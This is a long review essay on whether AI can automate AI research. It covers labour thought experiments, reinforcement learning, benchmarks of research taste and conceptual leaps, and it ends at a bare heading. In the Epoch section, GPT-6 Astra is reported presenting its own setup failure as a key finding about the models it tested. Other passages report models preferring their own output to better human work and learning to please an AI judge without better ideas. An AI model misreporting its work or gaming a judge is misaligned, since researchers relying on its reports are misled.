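People often find it hard to imagine what far more labour would do, and easier to imagine having far less. Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, build an argument on this. They describe three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of computing:

| Company | Time | Staff | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 1 week | 800 | none above today's median at a leading company |
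| NormalCorp | 1 year | 4,000 | as today |
| AutomatedCorp | 50 years | 200,000 | all world-class |

AutomatedCorp stands for a laboratory with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human and 50 times as fast. It spreads the same total amount of computing as NormalCorp over 50 years, so it has far fewer chips at any one time.

Most people expect SlowCorp to get very little done in its week. Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp could match it in at most a tenth of a year, which makes NormalCorp at least ten times as productive. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is nominally at least as large, so it should also bring a speed-up of at least ten times, and his best guess is 20. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to struggle but AutomatedCorp to gain little has to explain why today's laboratories happen to be at the point where extra labour stops helping.

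One possible explanation is that people in large teams get in each other's way, but the example already allows for this by multiplying the staff by 50 on the way up and dividing it by only 5 on the way down. Both changes would alter output by a factor of a little over 3 if output grew as staff^0.7 between 800 and 4,000 people and only as staff^0.3 beyond that (5^0.7 is about 3.1 and 50^0.3 is about 3.2).

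Another explanation is that companies hire until another dollar spent on staff is worth about as much as another dollar spent on chips. Similarly, a farm with the right amount of water for its land would lose most of its wheat if it lost most of its water, but would gain little from extra water. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the compute behind AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and the field never stopped benefiting from more staff or more chips. A sceptic can answer that the scarce input is experiments close to the size of the largest models, which have grown much less in supply.

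SlowCorp may also fail for reasons that would not affect AutomatedCorp. Its staff would have to use methods designed for people with months to spare and a normal number of chips, and a week would barely give them time to get started. AutomatedCorp's existing methods would not suit its resources either, but it would have decades to develop new ones. If this difference accounts for much of SlowCorp's failure, the comparison overstates what AutomatedCorp would gain.

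The most important asymmetry for the tail argument is in researcher quality. SlowCorp loses all its best researchers, while AutomatedCorp keeps them and raises everyone else to their level. If a few exceptional people produce most of the progress, losing them would be disastrous, but having 200,000 of them might be only modestly better than having ten.

The argument is a good reply to the view that more labour would make almost no difference. But the factor of ten is a guess about an imaginary company. More importantly, AutomatedCorp's workers already match the best human researcher, and Greenblatt and Lifland assume that the AIs' lack of variety is no longer a serious problem. So the thought experiment estimates what a laboratory could do with many exceptional workers, but doesn't explain how AI would become exceptional.

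### Learning from average players

Language models begin by imitating human writing, so one might expect a model trained on the work of average researchers to be no better at research than they are.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, tested this idea with chess. They trained small models to predict the next symbol in text records of games from the website Lichess. Each model saw only games by players below a certain rating, and was not given the rules, a view of the board or any reward for winning. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first was therefore about 500 points above the best players in its training data, and a player with that advantage over an opponent should score about 95%.

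The method was to lower the models' temperature, a setting that affects how often they play the most common moves. At the ordinary temperature, a model plays each move about as often as the players in its data did. Near zero, it plays the most common move almost every time. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the rest split evenly among six different mistakes. Each mistake is then made by only 10% of players, so lowering the temperature to near zero raises the model's rate of playing the best move from about 40% to almost 100%.

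In effect, the model takes a majority vote of everyone it has learned from, and mistakes that differ from player to player cancel out. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, an imitator cannot beat its best teacher without lowering the temperature. In their experiments, most of the benefit of lowering it came from large improvements in a few positions, probably because a weak player can play reasonably for most of a game and then lose it with one blunder.

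The vote helps only when the players' moves are varied enough. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 played no better than they did, and the researchers found that the moves in its data were less diverse. They suggested that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not play like an error-prone one rated 2000.

A vote also cannot correct a mistake that most people make. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, the model will fall into it every time. The same limit would apply to a model trained on the work of ordinary AI researchers. It could avoid their occasional individual slips, but it would inherit any wrong assumption that most of them share, and it would discard an unusual intuition held by one excellent researcher. The effect shows that a model trained on average work can be better than average, but Zhang, Zhu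 and colleagues state that it is not evidence that models can find solutions beyond human experts.

### Learning from results

Reinforcement learning relies much less on human examples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how it works for language models. The model generates many attempts at a problem and receives an outside signal of how well each one did, and training makes the kind of reasoning that succeeded more likely. The signal can come from a program that runs code, checks a proof or compares an answer with the correct one.

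*MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, started from scratch and learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It became better than any human and found new strategies. The rules determine who wins, so the quality of the feedback did not depend on how well people play.

For language models, a common method works on groups of attempts. Each attempt scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the training signal for it is

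(score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

If two attempts out of eight are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt gets a signal of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so the model becomes more likely to reason as it did in the correct ones. If all eight are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, so this kind of reinforcement learning can only build on successes the model has already had.

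### New ability or better reliability?

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably. They usually test this by letting a model try each problem many times and counting the problems it solves at least once.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one try per problem, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as the number of tries rose to tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, with 128 tries at each, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of them before training than after.

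A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model solves problem A in 10% of its tries and problem B in 1%. Training raises A to 90% and lowers B to zero. With one try per problem, the average score rises from 5.5% to 45%. With 256 tries per problem, the original model almost always solves A and has a 92% chance of solving B, for an average of 96%. The trained model averages only 50% because it never solves B.

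A model given hundreds of tries might guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the original model's correct answers to 25 very hard questions from one test. They found at least one valid solution for 24. Programming problems are also hard to pass by guessing. The work was a best-paper runner-up at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Later experiments have mostly found the same pattern. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score by 2.1 points with one try but lowered it by 3.4 points with 64 tries. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a small model could solve only after a short period of training, judging by its single most likely answer. With 64 tries at each problem, the original model solved all 29, although longer training did seem to add some modest new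 ability.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the source of the gain by having a small original model write solutions to competition problems. They substituted the trained model's choice of word or word fragment only where the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. Making the original model begin with "Alright" recovered 35%. So the original model could do nearly all of the reasoning, but it tended to choose wrongly at a few points. Making it stick more closely to its own preferences brought no consistent gain on these problems, which suggests that training had taught it something about what to choose at those points.

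In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first identified the problems a model could not solve in 256 tries. They then trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to a few of the problems at the edge of its ability, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning, and repeated the cycle three times. Across five models, the share of test problems solved within 256 tries rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with reinforcement learning without the teacher. A little outside help can therefore extend what a model can do, but such help would be hard to get for research taste, because exceptional researchers are rare and seldom write down why they chose one experiment over another.

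A model may not always need a teacher to gain new abilities. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), training in stages brought a model to a perfect score on one family of puzzles. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can create new abilities by perfecting small steps that the model can already do and combining them. For example, a model that gets each step of a 20-step problem right 30% of the time would solve the whole problem about once in 29 billion tries, which in practice means never. If training on easier problems raised its success rate on each step to 95%, it would solve the whole problem 36% of the time.

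The dispute is therefore partly about words. For long projects, such as most research, a large enough gain in reliability is a new ability. But greater reliability would not help with a problem that requires a step the model never takes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues collected 181 problems of this kind from school-level competitions, each of which at least one small open model had failed to solve in 1,024 tries. Three small models trained with reinforcement learning solved fewer than 10% of the problems they were given. Stronger models from OpenAI solved them, so the obstacle was specific to the small models. But the stronger models differ in many ways, so their success does not show that reinforcement learning removed the obstacle.

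Nearly all of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and much less training than leading laboratories can do. They are good evidence that short reinforcement learning on problems with known answers mostly improves reliability, but weaker evidence about frontier models. AlphaZero shows that reinforcement learning can exceed human ability when practice is unlimited and feedback is perfect.

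### When search becomes skill

More copies and more training can work together. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, many copies can find the solution by brute force, and training on that solution can teach the next model to find it in a few tries. That model can then search for solutions to harder problems. One of Forethought's interviewees proposed doing this with research by organising a huge number of AI workers so that together they outperform any one of them, then training the next model to imitate what the group produces.

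The cycle may also reduce the variety it depends on. If reinforcement learning raises a model's average but makes its attempts more alike, the next round of search gains less from each extra copy. This loss can be reduced. When Zhang, Lu and colleagues combined the original and trained models, the mixture kept nearly all of the trained model's gain on a single try and solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 tries, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. But it had to run both models at every step.

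The cycle also needs a reliable way to identify successes. A proof checker can identify correct proofs thousands of times an hour. A choice of research direction may take months to show results, and by then good judgement is hard to separate from luck. Laboratories could train models to predict the results of small experiments, which finish quickly, or to learn from records of past projects. But a model trained on small experiments might become very good at choosing small experiments and still misjudge which ideas will work in a large model.

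## How good is AI's research taste?

Research taste is hard to test because its results come slowly and depend partly on luck, so for a long time forecasters had to rely on expert opinion alone. In 2026 several groups built direct tests, and the results seem to contradict each other. In one, the best model matched hired experts' results with less than half as much computing. In another, nearly every leading model did no better than chance at picking the research proposal that experts preferred.

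The results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests measure different parts of research taste. A model may be good at improving a design once it has results but poor at judging beforehand which project is worth doing.

### Designing experiments on a fixed problem

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates experimental taste from coding skill by dividing each project between two roles. The Researcher, which is the model under test, describes an experiment in words and reads the results, but cannot write or run experiment code. The Coder, which is always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and reports back. A human expert can take the Researcher's place, and the Coder gets no information about whether it is working with a human or a model.

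The eight tasks include choosing training data, fine-tuning a model and predicting human preferences. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that no model can train on them, but they published a similar task that they did not use. In that task, the Researcher has to select 500 million tokens (words or word fragments) from about five billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages. The aim is to train a small model that predicts text well in all nine, weighted equally. An equal split would give each language about 55 million tokens, but the pool has only 12 million in Zulu. The Researcher must decide how often to repeat the Zulu text, how strictly to remove menus and cookie notices, and how to order the data.

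Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of chip time. The Researcher sees a score on one set of data after every submission, but the final result depends on a second, hidden set.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to first spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the relevant field, and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts tried each task, and the best human attempt became the baseline.

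To get a compute multiplier, they take the final score of whichever attempt did worse and ask how much chip time each side needed to reach it:

compute multiplier = expert's hours to reach that score / model's hours to reach it

The worse attempt counts as having used its full 40 hours. If the model reached the expert's final score after 20 hours, the multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the expert reached the model's final score after 10 hours, it is 10/40 = 0.25. They take the geometric mean of the six attempts at each task, and then of the eight tasks, so a 4 on one task and a 0.25 on another average out to 1. For models far from the human level, they first compare with another model and then convert the result.

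The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.30, which means it needed about 43% of the baseline's chip time. An attempt cost $282 on average, against $9,123 for a human expert. But the multiplier's 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often differs by orders of magnitude between them.

### How strong is the human baseline?

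With 24 experts and eight tasks, the baseline for each task is typically the best of about three people. The experts were specialists but were not selected as the top researchers in their fields, so beating them does not show that AI matches exceptional researchers.

The AI Futures Project's survey allows a rough guess at how far AI still is from an exceptional researcher. In the survey, one standard deviation multiplied taste by about 1.5, and a one-in-a-thousand researcher had 3.7 times the median taste. The best of three people is on average about 0.85 standard deviations above their group's mean, so if the hired experts were typical of researchers at a leading laboratory, the baseline would be about 1.4 times the laboratory median. The one-in-a-thousand researcher would then be about 2.6 times as good as the baseline, slightly more than Opus 5.5's 2.3.

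This estimate combines two weak numbers, one from an opinion survey and the other from small tasks on one chip. It also compares the model's average attempt with the best of three human attempts, which partly reflects luck, so the test is harder for the model. Still, the estimate suggests that Opus 5.5 could be close to the best people at this kind of work, though the confidence interval is wide enough that it could also be well behind or well ahead of them.

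### Two very different rates of improvement

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. Among models that were at the frontier on release, the compute multiplier doubled every 14.0 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). When they compared only final scores, ignoring how quickly the models reached them, performance doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration.

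The two trends can both be right because progress within a project slows down, so late in a project a slightly better researcher saves a lot of time. Suppose an expert finishes with a score of 100. One model passes 100 after 30 hours and finishes at 102, and the next passes 100 after 15 hours and finishes at 105. The final score has risen by 3%, but the compute multiplier has doubled from 1.3 to 2.7.

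The faster trend is the relevant one for a laboratory short of chips, which benefits from the time saved, but the slower trend matters more to a laboratory that wants a better result than anyone has had before. Each attempt runs one experiment at a time, so a multiplier of two on the faster trend means getting the same result in half the time on the same chip. It does not mean getting that result in the same time with half as many chips, because a larger cluster runs more experiments at once but gives a researcher no extra rounds of learning from them.

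### Noise, foresight and missing scores

The transcripts show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, a weakness not visible in the average scores. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, so a small gain may be chance. The strongest human experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement smaller than it. If a researcher tries twenty useless changes once each, the best of them will on average look almost two standard deviations better than no change. Adopting that change does little harm on a small task, but it could do far more in a laboratory's main training run.

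A researcher who can foresee how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. To measure this foresight in models, Jaffe and Sherburn gave them descriptions of 1,173 experiments, along with earlier results from the same projects, and asked them to predict the scores. The best models had closed about half the gap between guessing that the score will be the same as last time and the best accuracy that random variation allows. Progress was only about another eighth of the gap each year, a trend that would bring them to 90% in October 2030. So the sharp rise in compute efficiency probably comes more from better use of feedback than from better foresight. Newer models do keep improving for longer, with 43% of Fable 5.1's attempts getting better after the thirtieth hour, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

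More thinking may help too. In one variant, Claude Opus 5.0 had to keep reasoning while its experiments ran. It often wrote down numerical predictions beforehand, and rules for stopping an experiment early. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the ordinary version, but the interval was 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect.

Researchers at the frontier seldom have a reliable score to guide them. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the scores from the models, telling them only that a hidden score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Both models nearly always built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that it expected to resemble the hidden data, while Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and results on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

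With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The human experts never tried the harder version, so the comparison is between a model without scores and a person with them. People would presumably have done worse without scores too. The halving is a rough estimate of how much a clear score helps a model, but it provides little evidence about whether models depend on scores more than people do.

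### Judging other people's proposals

Researchers have to decide which proposed experiments should get computing power. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton tested AI models' judgment at Anthropic using proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems. The models had to predict which of two proposals an experienced researcher would prefer.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. One question was what research would help when defences against malicious instructions hidden in a model's input do well on benchmarks but fail in real use. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them considered each question, first alone and then in pairs, and could then revise their scores.

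Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. To get usable labels, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with the labels on the remaining 92 pairs 77% of the time.

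Claude Fable 5 got 60% right, and none of the other 18 models did clearly better than chance. Even 60% is not very convincing. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would score within about five points of 50% two-thirds of the time, so 60% is nearly two standard errors above chance. If all 19 models guessed independently, the chance of at least one doing that well would be roughly 40%. But Fable 5's accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it had more time to think, which is some evidence of real ability.

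Part of the failure seems to come from biases that training could change. Reversing the order of two proposals shifted a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favoured proposals that closely answered the original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on pairs of proposals that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs.

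The test may also be unusually hard for models because Opus 4.6 both wrote the proposals and repeatedly filtered them. Those that remained had already looked good to a language model, so they are likely to differ in ways that models tend to miss. Proposals written by people, including some obviously bad ones, might be easier to rank.

More fundamentally, nobody carried out the proposals, so the correct answer is whatever a confident researcher preferred. Researchers most often attributed their disagreements to different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise (23%), and different weights on importance, novelty and ease (21%). A model that disagreed with them on such questions could be right. Still, the results show that most models cannot yet stand in for an experienced researcher's opinion, even where researchers mostly agree.

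### Coming up with ideas

In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) judged AI agents' research proposals by comparing them with later research instead of relying on opinions. They gave the agents the literature of four areas of AI research up to the end of 2025 and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. Then they checked how closely the proposals resembled papers published between January and August 2026.

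One language model summarised each document's problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution, and another checked for matches. Rare matches counted for more. Zhong and colleagues set a human level by comparing the 2026 papers with one another. These scores were only 11% to 14%, because researchers seldom have the same idea. The agents averaged 18% of the human level, or a score of about 2%. They did somewhat better at citing the same literature, reaching 26% of the human level.

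The agents arrived at the same problems as researchers much more often than at the same solutions. One 2026 paper studied models made of many specialised parts, called experts, which take time to move in and out of memory. The researchers trained the component that selects experts to favour recently used ones. One AI proposal was to leave the model unchanged and predict which experts it would need, so that they could be loaded early. This counts as a miss on approach, though it might work just as well. A second proposal from the same AI model was nearly the same as the paper's approach.

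Writing more proposals helped little. Zhong and colleagues expanded some sets of 300 proposals to between 3.8 and 17 times their original size, and the matches levelled off far below the human level. One would expect this if copies of a model make highly correlated attempts.

However, agreement with later papers is a poor measure of taste. Researchers follow fashions, and someone writing in July 2026 could draw on papers from that spring that the agents could not see. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, the oldest model in the test, matched more human ideas than any other model, but expert reviewers rated its proposals lowest.

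Those reviews are better evidence. Eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents, half of them AI proposals and half 2026 papers, without being told which were which. These are their average scores out of 100:

| | 2026 papers | AI proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 63 | 58 |
| Soundness | 50 | 39 |
| Feasibility | 75 | 64 |
| Expected success | 71 | 50 |
| Overall | 49 | 39 |

The agents wrote almost as well as people, but reviewers doubted that the agents' ideas would work. Agents' proposals that resembled no human paper scored lowest for expected success, at 47. Reviewers were not simply penalising unusual ideas, because human papers with no AI counterpart scored 72, slightly more than the other human papers.

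The comparison still gives people an advantage. Researchers have usually run their experiments and dropped the ideas that failed before they publish a paper, whereas the agents submitted ideas that nobody had tested. Reviewers also identified the AI proposals as AI-written 86% of the time (and wrongly said the same of 39% of the human papers), which may have influenced the scores they gave.

The choice of models limits the conclusion even more, because none of the six was a frontier model and most were small or cheap, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. DeepSeek-V4-Flash already beat the human papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, though not on feasibility or expected success. The 18% figure is therefore weak evidence of how Opus 5.5 or GPT-6.2 Astra would do.

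A larger trial gave agents more freedom and let them carry out their ideas. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that 936 agents worked for 12 weeks on broad themes set by people, choosing their own hypotheses and designs. In a blind comparison with recent human preprints, their papers scored higher for experimental rigour but lower for novelty and significance. Without human direction, the agents chose rather timid projects, clustering around small open models and minor variations on existing benchmarks. Language models provided at least some of the ratings, and the agents may have lacked the resources to study larger models. Even so, the trial provides some of the most direct evidence on how agents choose research problems.

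### Whole research tasks

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects and running pilot experiments. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. An employee who submitted the same work would have had to revise it.

The models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. In one pilot, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models' abilities. This was a failure of experimental taste, because someone who understood the experiment would have suspected the setup first.

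Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models in November. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious fault in a system that has to decide when a project is finished. The averages include jobs such as graphic design, so they don't measure research taste alone.

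Epoch has also tested whether agents can come up with something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents had to find a training technique as useful as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of chip time.

### Why the results differ

| Test | What the AI has to do | Standard of comparison | Result |
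|---|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Design experiments on a fixed problem | Best of a few hired experts | Best model 2.3 times as efficient |
| Baig and colleagues | Pick the better of two proposals | Researchers' preferences | Best model 60%, experts 77% |
| Zhong and colleagues | Propose research ideas | Papers from the following year | 18% of the human level |
| Hong | Do a research group's ordinary work | Standard for employees | No model met it |
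| Owen and Bye | Find a new training technique | A technique from a recent paper | At most 15% of its gain |

Newer models do better, but that cannot fully explain why results differ, because they also differ for the same model. Opus 5.0 was about as efficient as the human baseline on four of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, but near chance at judging safety proposals.

The most important difference between TasteVal and judging proposals is probably feedback. In TasteVal, a model that starts with a bad idea gets results within hours and can try something else, so persistence and quick correction can make up for a weak first guess. A model judging a proposal has to decide once, without seeing any results. There is also weak evidence that efficiency dropped when Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores, which would fit this explanation.

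The tests also require different amounts of originality. In TasteVal, tuning and combining known methods is enough to beat the experts, and the labelling process classed no submission from either the models or the experts as a new invention. Owen and Bye's agents had to match a newly published technique, so ordinary tuning was less likely to be enough.

Finally, only some of the tests measure results. Jaffe and Sherburn trained real models and scored them, so a strange idea that worked would have counted in full. Baig and colleagues reward agreement with people, as do Zhong and colleagues in their matching test. A model with better taste than its judges would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. There is no sign that current models have better taste than their judges, but such tests will become less useful as models improve.

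### Can a model learn taste?

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations as the signal for reinforcement learning. They collected about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, where one paper had many more citations than the other, and trained models to choose the more cited paper by reading both titles and abstracts.

Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above the 81.6% of GPT-5.4, a much stronger general model. An answer counted only if it was correct with the two papers shown in either order, so random guessing would score about 25%. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, which were newer than any in the training data. It also predicted which papers had received higher scores from conference reviewers. When Tong and colleagues controlled for author and institution,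 or for topic, training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points, so the model had not just learned to recognise famous names and popular subjects.

Predicting which papers will be cited more is easiest when their citation counts differ widely. Leading models of late 2025 did badly at ranking 38 fairly successful reinforcement learning papers by how fast they gathered citations. A laboratory usually faces this harder kind of choice, because its researchers have already thrown out the obviously weak ideas.

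Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge to teach another model to propose ideas. The model read a recent paper and wrote several follow-up ideas, the judge compared them in pairs, and the ideas that won most often earned the highest reward. After training, the 30-billion-parameter model's ideas beat those of its original version 81.5% of the time and those of three leading models 54.2% of the time on average.

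These figures are less impressive than they look because language models decided the winners and nobody ran the experiments. A model can learn to write abstracts that appeal to a language model without having better ideas. In a control experiment, Tong and colleagues used a judge with no citation training, and the win rate was already 73.0%. Citation training added 8.5 points, so most of the improvement came from training the model to score well with an AI judge.

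### Do citations measure taste?

A frequently cited paper has usually been useful to other researchers, and usefulness is part of what researchers with good taste aim for. But papers also attract citations because they introduce a popular dataset, survey a crowded subject or appear just as a topic becomes fashionable. Citations also lead to more citations, as the disputes about the *Q* model showed. A judge trained on citations from the 1870s would have rated Mendel's work unimportant.

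Timing matters even more, because a finished paper's abstract describes what the authors found, while a researcher has to choose a project before anyone knows the result. Recognising an important result is part of taste, but it is much easier than foreseeing one. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that most earlier tests of research judgement share this problem, because they are based on completed work.

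Citations are also a limited measure for AI companies, because their most valuable findings often go unpublished and so collect none. A company wants to know whether a change will improve its next model, which is a different question from whether other people will write about it.

Researchers' ratings are another possible reward, but Baig and colleagues' study shows how noisy they are without careful filtering. Experimental results are less noisy. Each of Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks gives a score within minutes of finishing an experiment, and a laboratory could build thousands of similar tasks and train models by rewarding them for reaching good scores with little compute. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that leading companies may not yet be training for this directly. If so, experimental taste could improve quickly once they start. The same method would improve models' choice of problems much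 more slowly.

### What AI has and what nobody has measured

The best models already have good experimental taste when someone else has chosen the problem, experiments are small and a reliable score comes back quickly. Some real work at AI laboratories is like this, such as tuning a training recipe on small models. When no score is available, the models' main weaknesses are that they trust single results, overlook flaws in their own setup and are too easily satisfied with their work. A careful supervisor would look for the same weaknesses in a junior researcher.

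The evidence about judging and proposing ideas is less certain. Current tests suggest that models are worse than experienced researchers at both, but one test relies on opinions about 92 pairs and the other left out the strongest models. Reports from inside laboratories suggest the same. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists research judgement and experiment planning among the things OpenAI's agents still struggle with. OpenAI's researchers believe they are better than AI at choosing promising directions, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). One of them, who works on the initial training of models, was not at all sure this advantage would last. Researchers have an obvious reason to rate their own judgement highly, but they also see more of the agents' work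 than outside testers do.

Nobody has published a good measurement of how well AI makes the most expensive research decisions, such as which problem a team should spend a year on, when to abandon a direction that has produced a few encouraging results, and whether a gain in small models will hold up in a full-sized one. No public test compares AI with the field's best researchers either. Laboratories could start by testing predictions about scale, since they have private records of which small-scale gains held up in large training runs. They could show a model only the early results, ask it to predict the rest, and give their best researchers the same cases.

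## Can AI make conceptual leaps, or does it only recombine?

Even if AI systems designed excellent experiments, people might still have to supply every new concept. Thomas Wolf expects something like this, at least from systems built the way they are now. Most of the evidence from AI research fits his view, but human researchers produce new concepts less often than one might think. In mathematics, AI has also solved problems that experts had expected to require new concepts.

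### Combining, exploring and transforming

In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three ways of having a new idea. People can combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when someone borrows a method from one field to solve a problem in another. They can explore a space of possibilities whose rules they accept, as a chess player does when she finds a new opening. Or they can transform the space by changing its rules, which allows ideas that were impossible under the old ones. Nineteenth-century mathematicians did this when they dropped Euclid's assumption about parallel lines and developed new geometries.

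Recombination includes combination and much of exploration, while a conceptual leap is a transformation. The best-known example of machine creativity is one of exploration. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, its 37th move in one game was one no human would have played. Wolf, in *The Einstein AI model*, calls this a straight-A student's answer to a question set by the rules of Go. He thinks an achievement like Einstein's would be more like inventing Go, a comparison he repeated to Fortune (2025).

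### Why AI might stay inside existing ideas

Wolf writes that he was a straight-A student who could predict exam questions, and then a mediocre researcher who found it hard to question what he had learned. He thinks language models have the same weakness. Companies train them to be obliging assistants and test them on hard questions with known answers. This makes them good at filling the gaps between things people already know, which he calls "manifold filling", but does not prepare them to suggest that everyone is wrong, as Copernicus did about the Earth. Wolf guesses that science gets one or two real shifts a year, but that these account for most of a century's progress.

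Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that training data limits AI's ability to make conceptual leaps. Most machine-learning systems learn by reducing their errors on a dataset whose categories someone chose in advance. In the mid-nineteenth century, when doctors thought bad air caused disease, the physician William Farr mapped cholera deaths in London and found more of them on low ground. He concluded that harmful vapours collected there, but the real cause was contaminated water from the Thames, which was closer to the low districts. A model trained on Farr's records might have predicted deaths very well without identifying water as the cause, because the records were about air.

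This is a good objection to a system that only fits a dataset. An agent that can search for information and run experiments is less limited by the data it starts with. It could find out where each household got its water, as the physician John Snow did, though it would still need a reason to look.

Roberta Raileanu, who leads the open-endedness team at Google DeepMind, thinks the main difficulty is defining the reward. According to Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026), an account of a talk she gave, research agents working on the same open problems as human experts improve early and then stall, while the people keep improving. Reinforcement learning can find solutions that no human would try, but only after someone has defined success. Nobody knows how to score novelty, or an apparent dead end that will prove useful in ten years. Early computers needed the vacuum tube, whose inventors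 wanted to amplify radio signals. Someone in the 1800s who rewarded only progress towards a computer might have improved the abacus and never developed the vacuum tube.

Raileanu's stopgap is to have a language model judge what people would find interesting, and to keep a varied stock of ideas in case some can be combined later. Like Wolf and the Asimov Press essay, she treats the lack of conceptual leaps as a flaw in how people train AI, which they might be able to fix.

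### Human discoveries are often recombinations too

An Asimov Press essay credits Darwin with stepping outside the biology of his day, but also notes that he did so by borrowing from Charles Lyell's geology and from Thomas Malthus's economics, which described competition for scarce resources.

Special relativity also drew on more existing material than many people assume. Physicists believed light travelled through a medium called the ether. When experiments failed to detect it, Hendrik Lorentz proposed that objects moving through the ether shrink in the direction of travel, which would hide the ether's effects. Einstein's theory at first explained the known data about as well as Lorentz's did. His main advance was to start from two simple principles and do without the ether. In AI, the transformer similarly kept an existing mechanism, attention, and dropped the recurrent design around it.

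A conceptual leap can come from combining old ideas or dropping one, so a system that only recombines ideas might still make a leap. AI may even be well placed to find unusual combinations, because models learn from far more fields than any scientist can.

A sceptic can reply that almost any idea looks like a combination in hindsight. Ten thousand known ideas can form about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three, nearly all worthless. Darwin's achievement was to pick a good combination and see how much it explained. This reply is fair, but if the rare skill is choosing among combinations, then AI lacks research taste, which may improve gradually, rather than a separate ability to invent.

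### The relativity test

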